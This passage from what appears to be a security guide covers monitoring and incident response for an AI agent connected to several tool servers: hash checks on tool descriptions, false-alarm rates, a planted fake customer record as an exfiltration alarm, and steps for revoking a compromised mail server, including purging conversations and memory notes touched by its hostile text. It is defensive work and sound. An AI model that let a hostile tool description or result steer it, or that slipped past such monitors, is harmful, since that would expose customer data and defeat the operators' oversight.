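Hash checks catch changed descriptions automatically. The other signs are less certain, and because attacks are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. If 1 call in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that flags 1% of harmless calls raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful call. Combining signs helps. For example, a call to an unexpected server deserves more attention if the agent has just read a stranger's email and the arguments contain customer data.

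Markers are also useful in everyday operation. The company can leave an invented customer in the real database and raise an alarm whenever that name appears in an outgoing call. Few legitimate tasks need that record, so this alarm should be more reliable than most, but it won't detect theft of other customers' records.

### Revoking one server

When a server looks compromised, the company should be able to cut it off while the others keep working. If the suspect is the mail server, the operator can proceed as follows:

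1. Remove it from the approved list, and make every host and gateway refuse further calls to it. Since the July revision removed sessions, they have to apply the block to each request.
2. Revoke its tokens with the service that issued them. Stopping the process is not enough, because an attacker may have copied them.
3. End every conversation that contains the server's text, and remove any notes those conversations saved to memory. A hostile description or result can still influence the model after the server has gone.
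4. Stop the process, but keep its image and logs for the investigation.
5. Search the log for data the server received and for calls to other servers that followed its text. Replace any password or token that it may have seen.

This works only if the server has its own credentials. If all five servers used one company-wide token, revoking it would stop them all. If all five tools ran in one server, the company would have to shut down the database and file tools too to stop a compromised mail tool, because the attacker might control the whole process.

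The company should practise revoking the mail server's access on the test copy. The tester then tries the server's old token, starts a call from each host and checks that the files and database still work. Some services accept a revoked access token until it expires, so the tester should record how long the old token remains usable. If that is too long, the company can issue tokens with shorter lifetimes.
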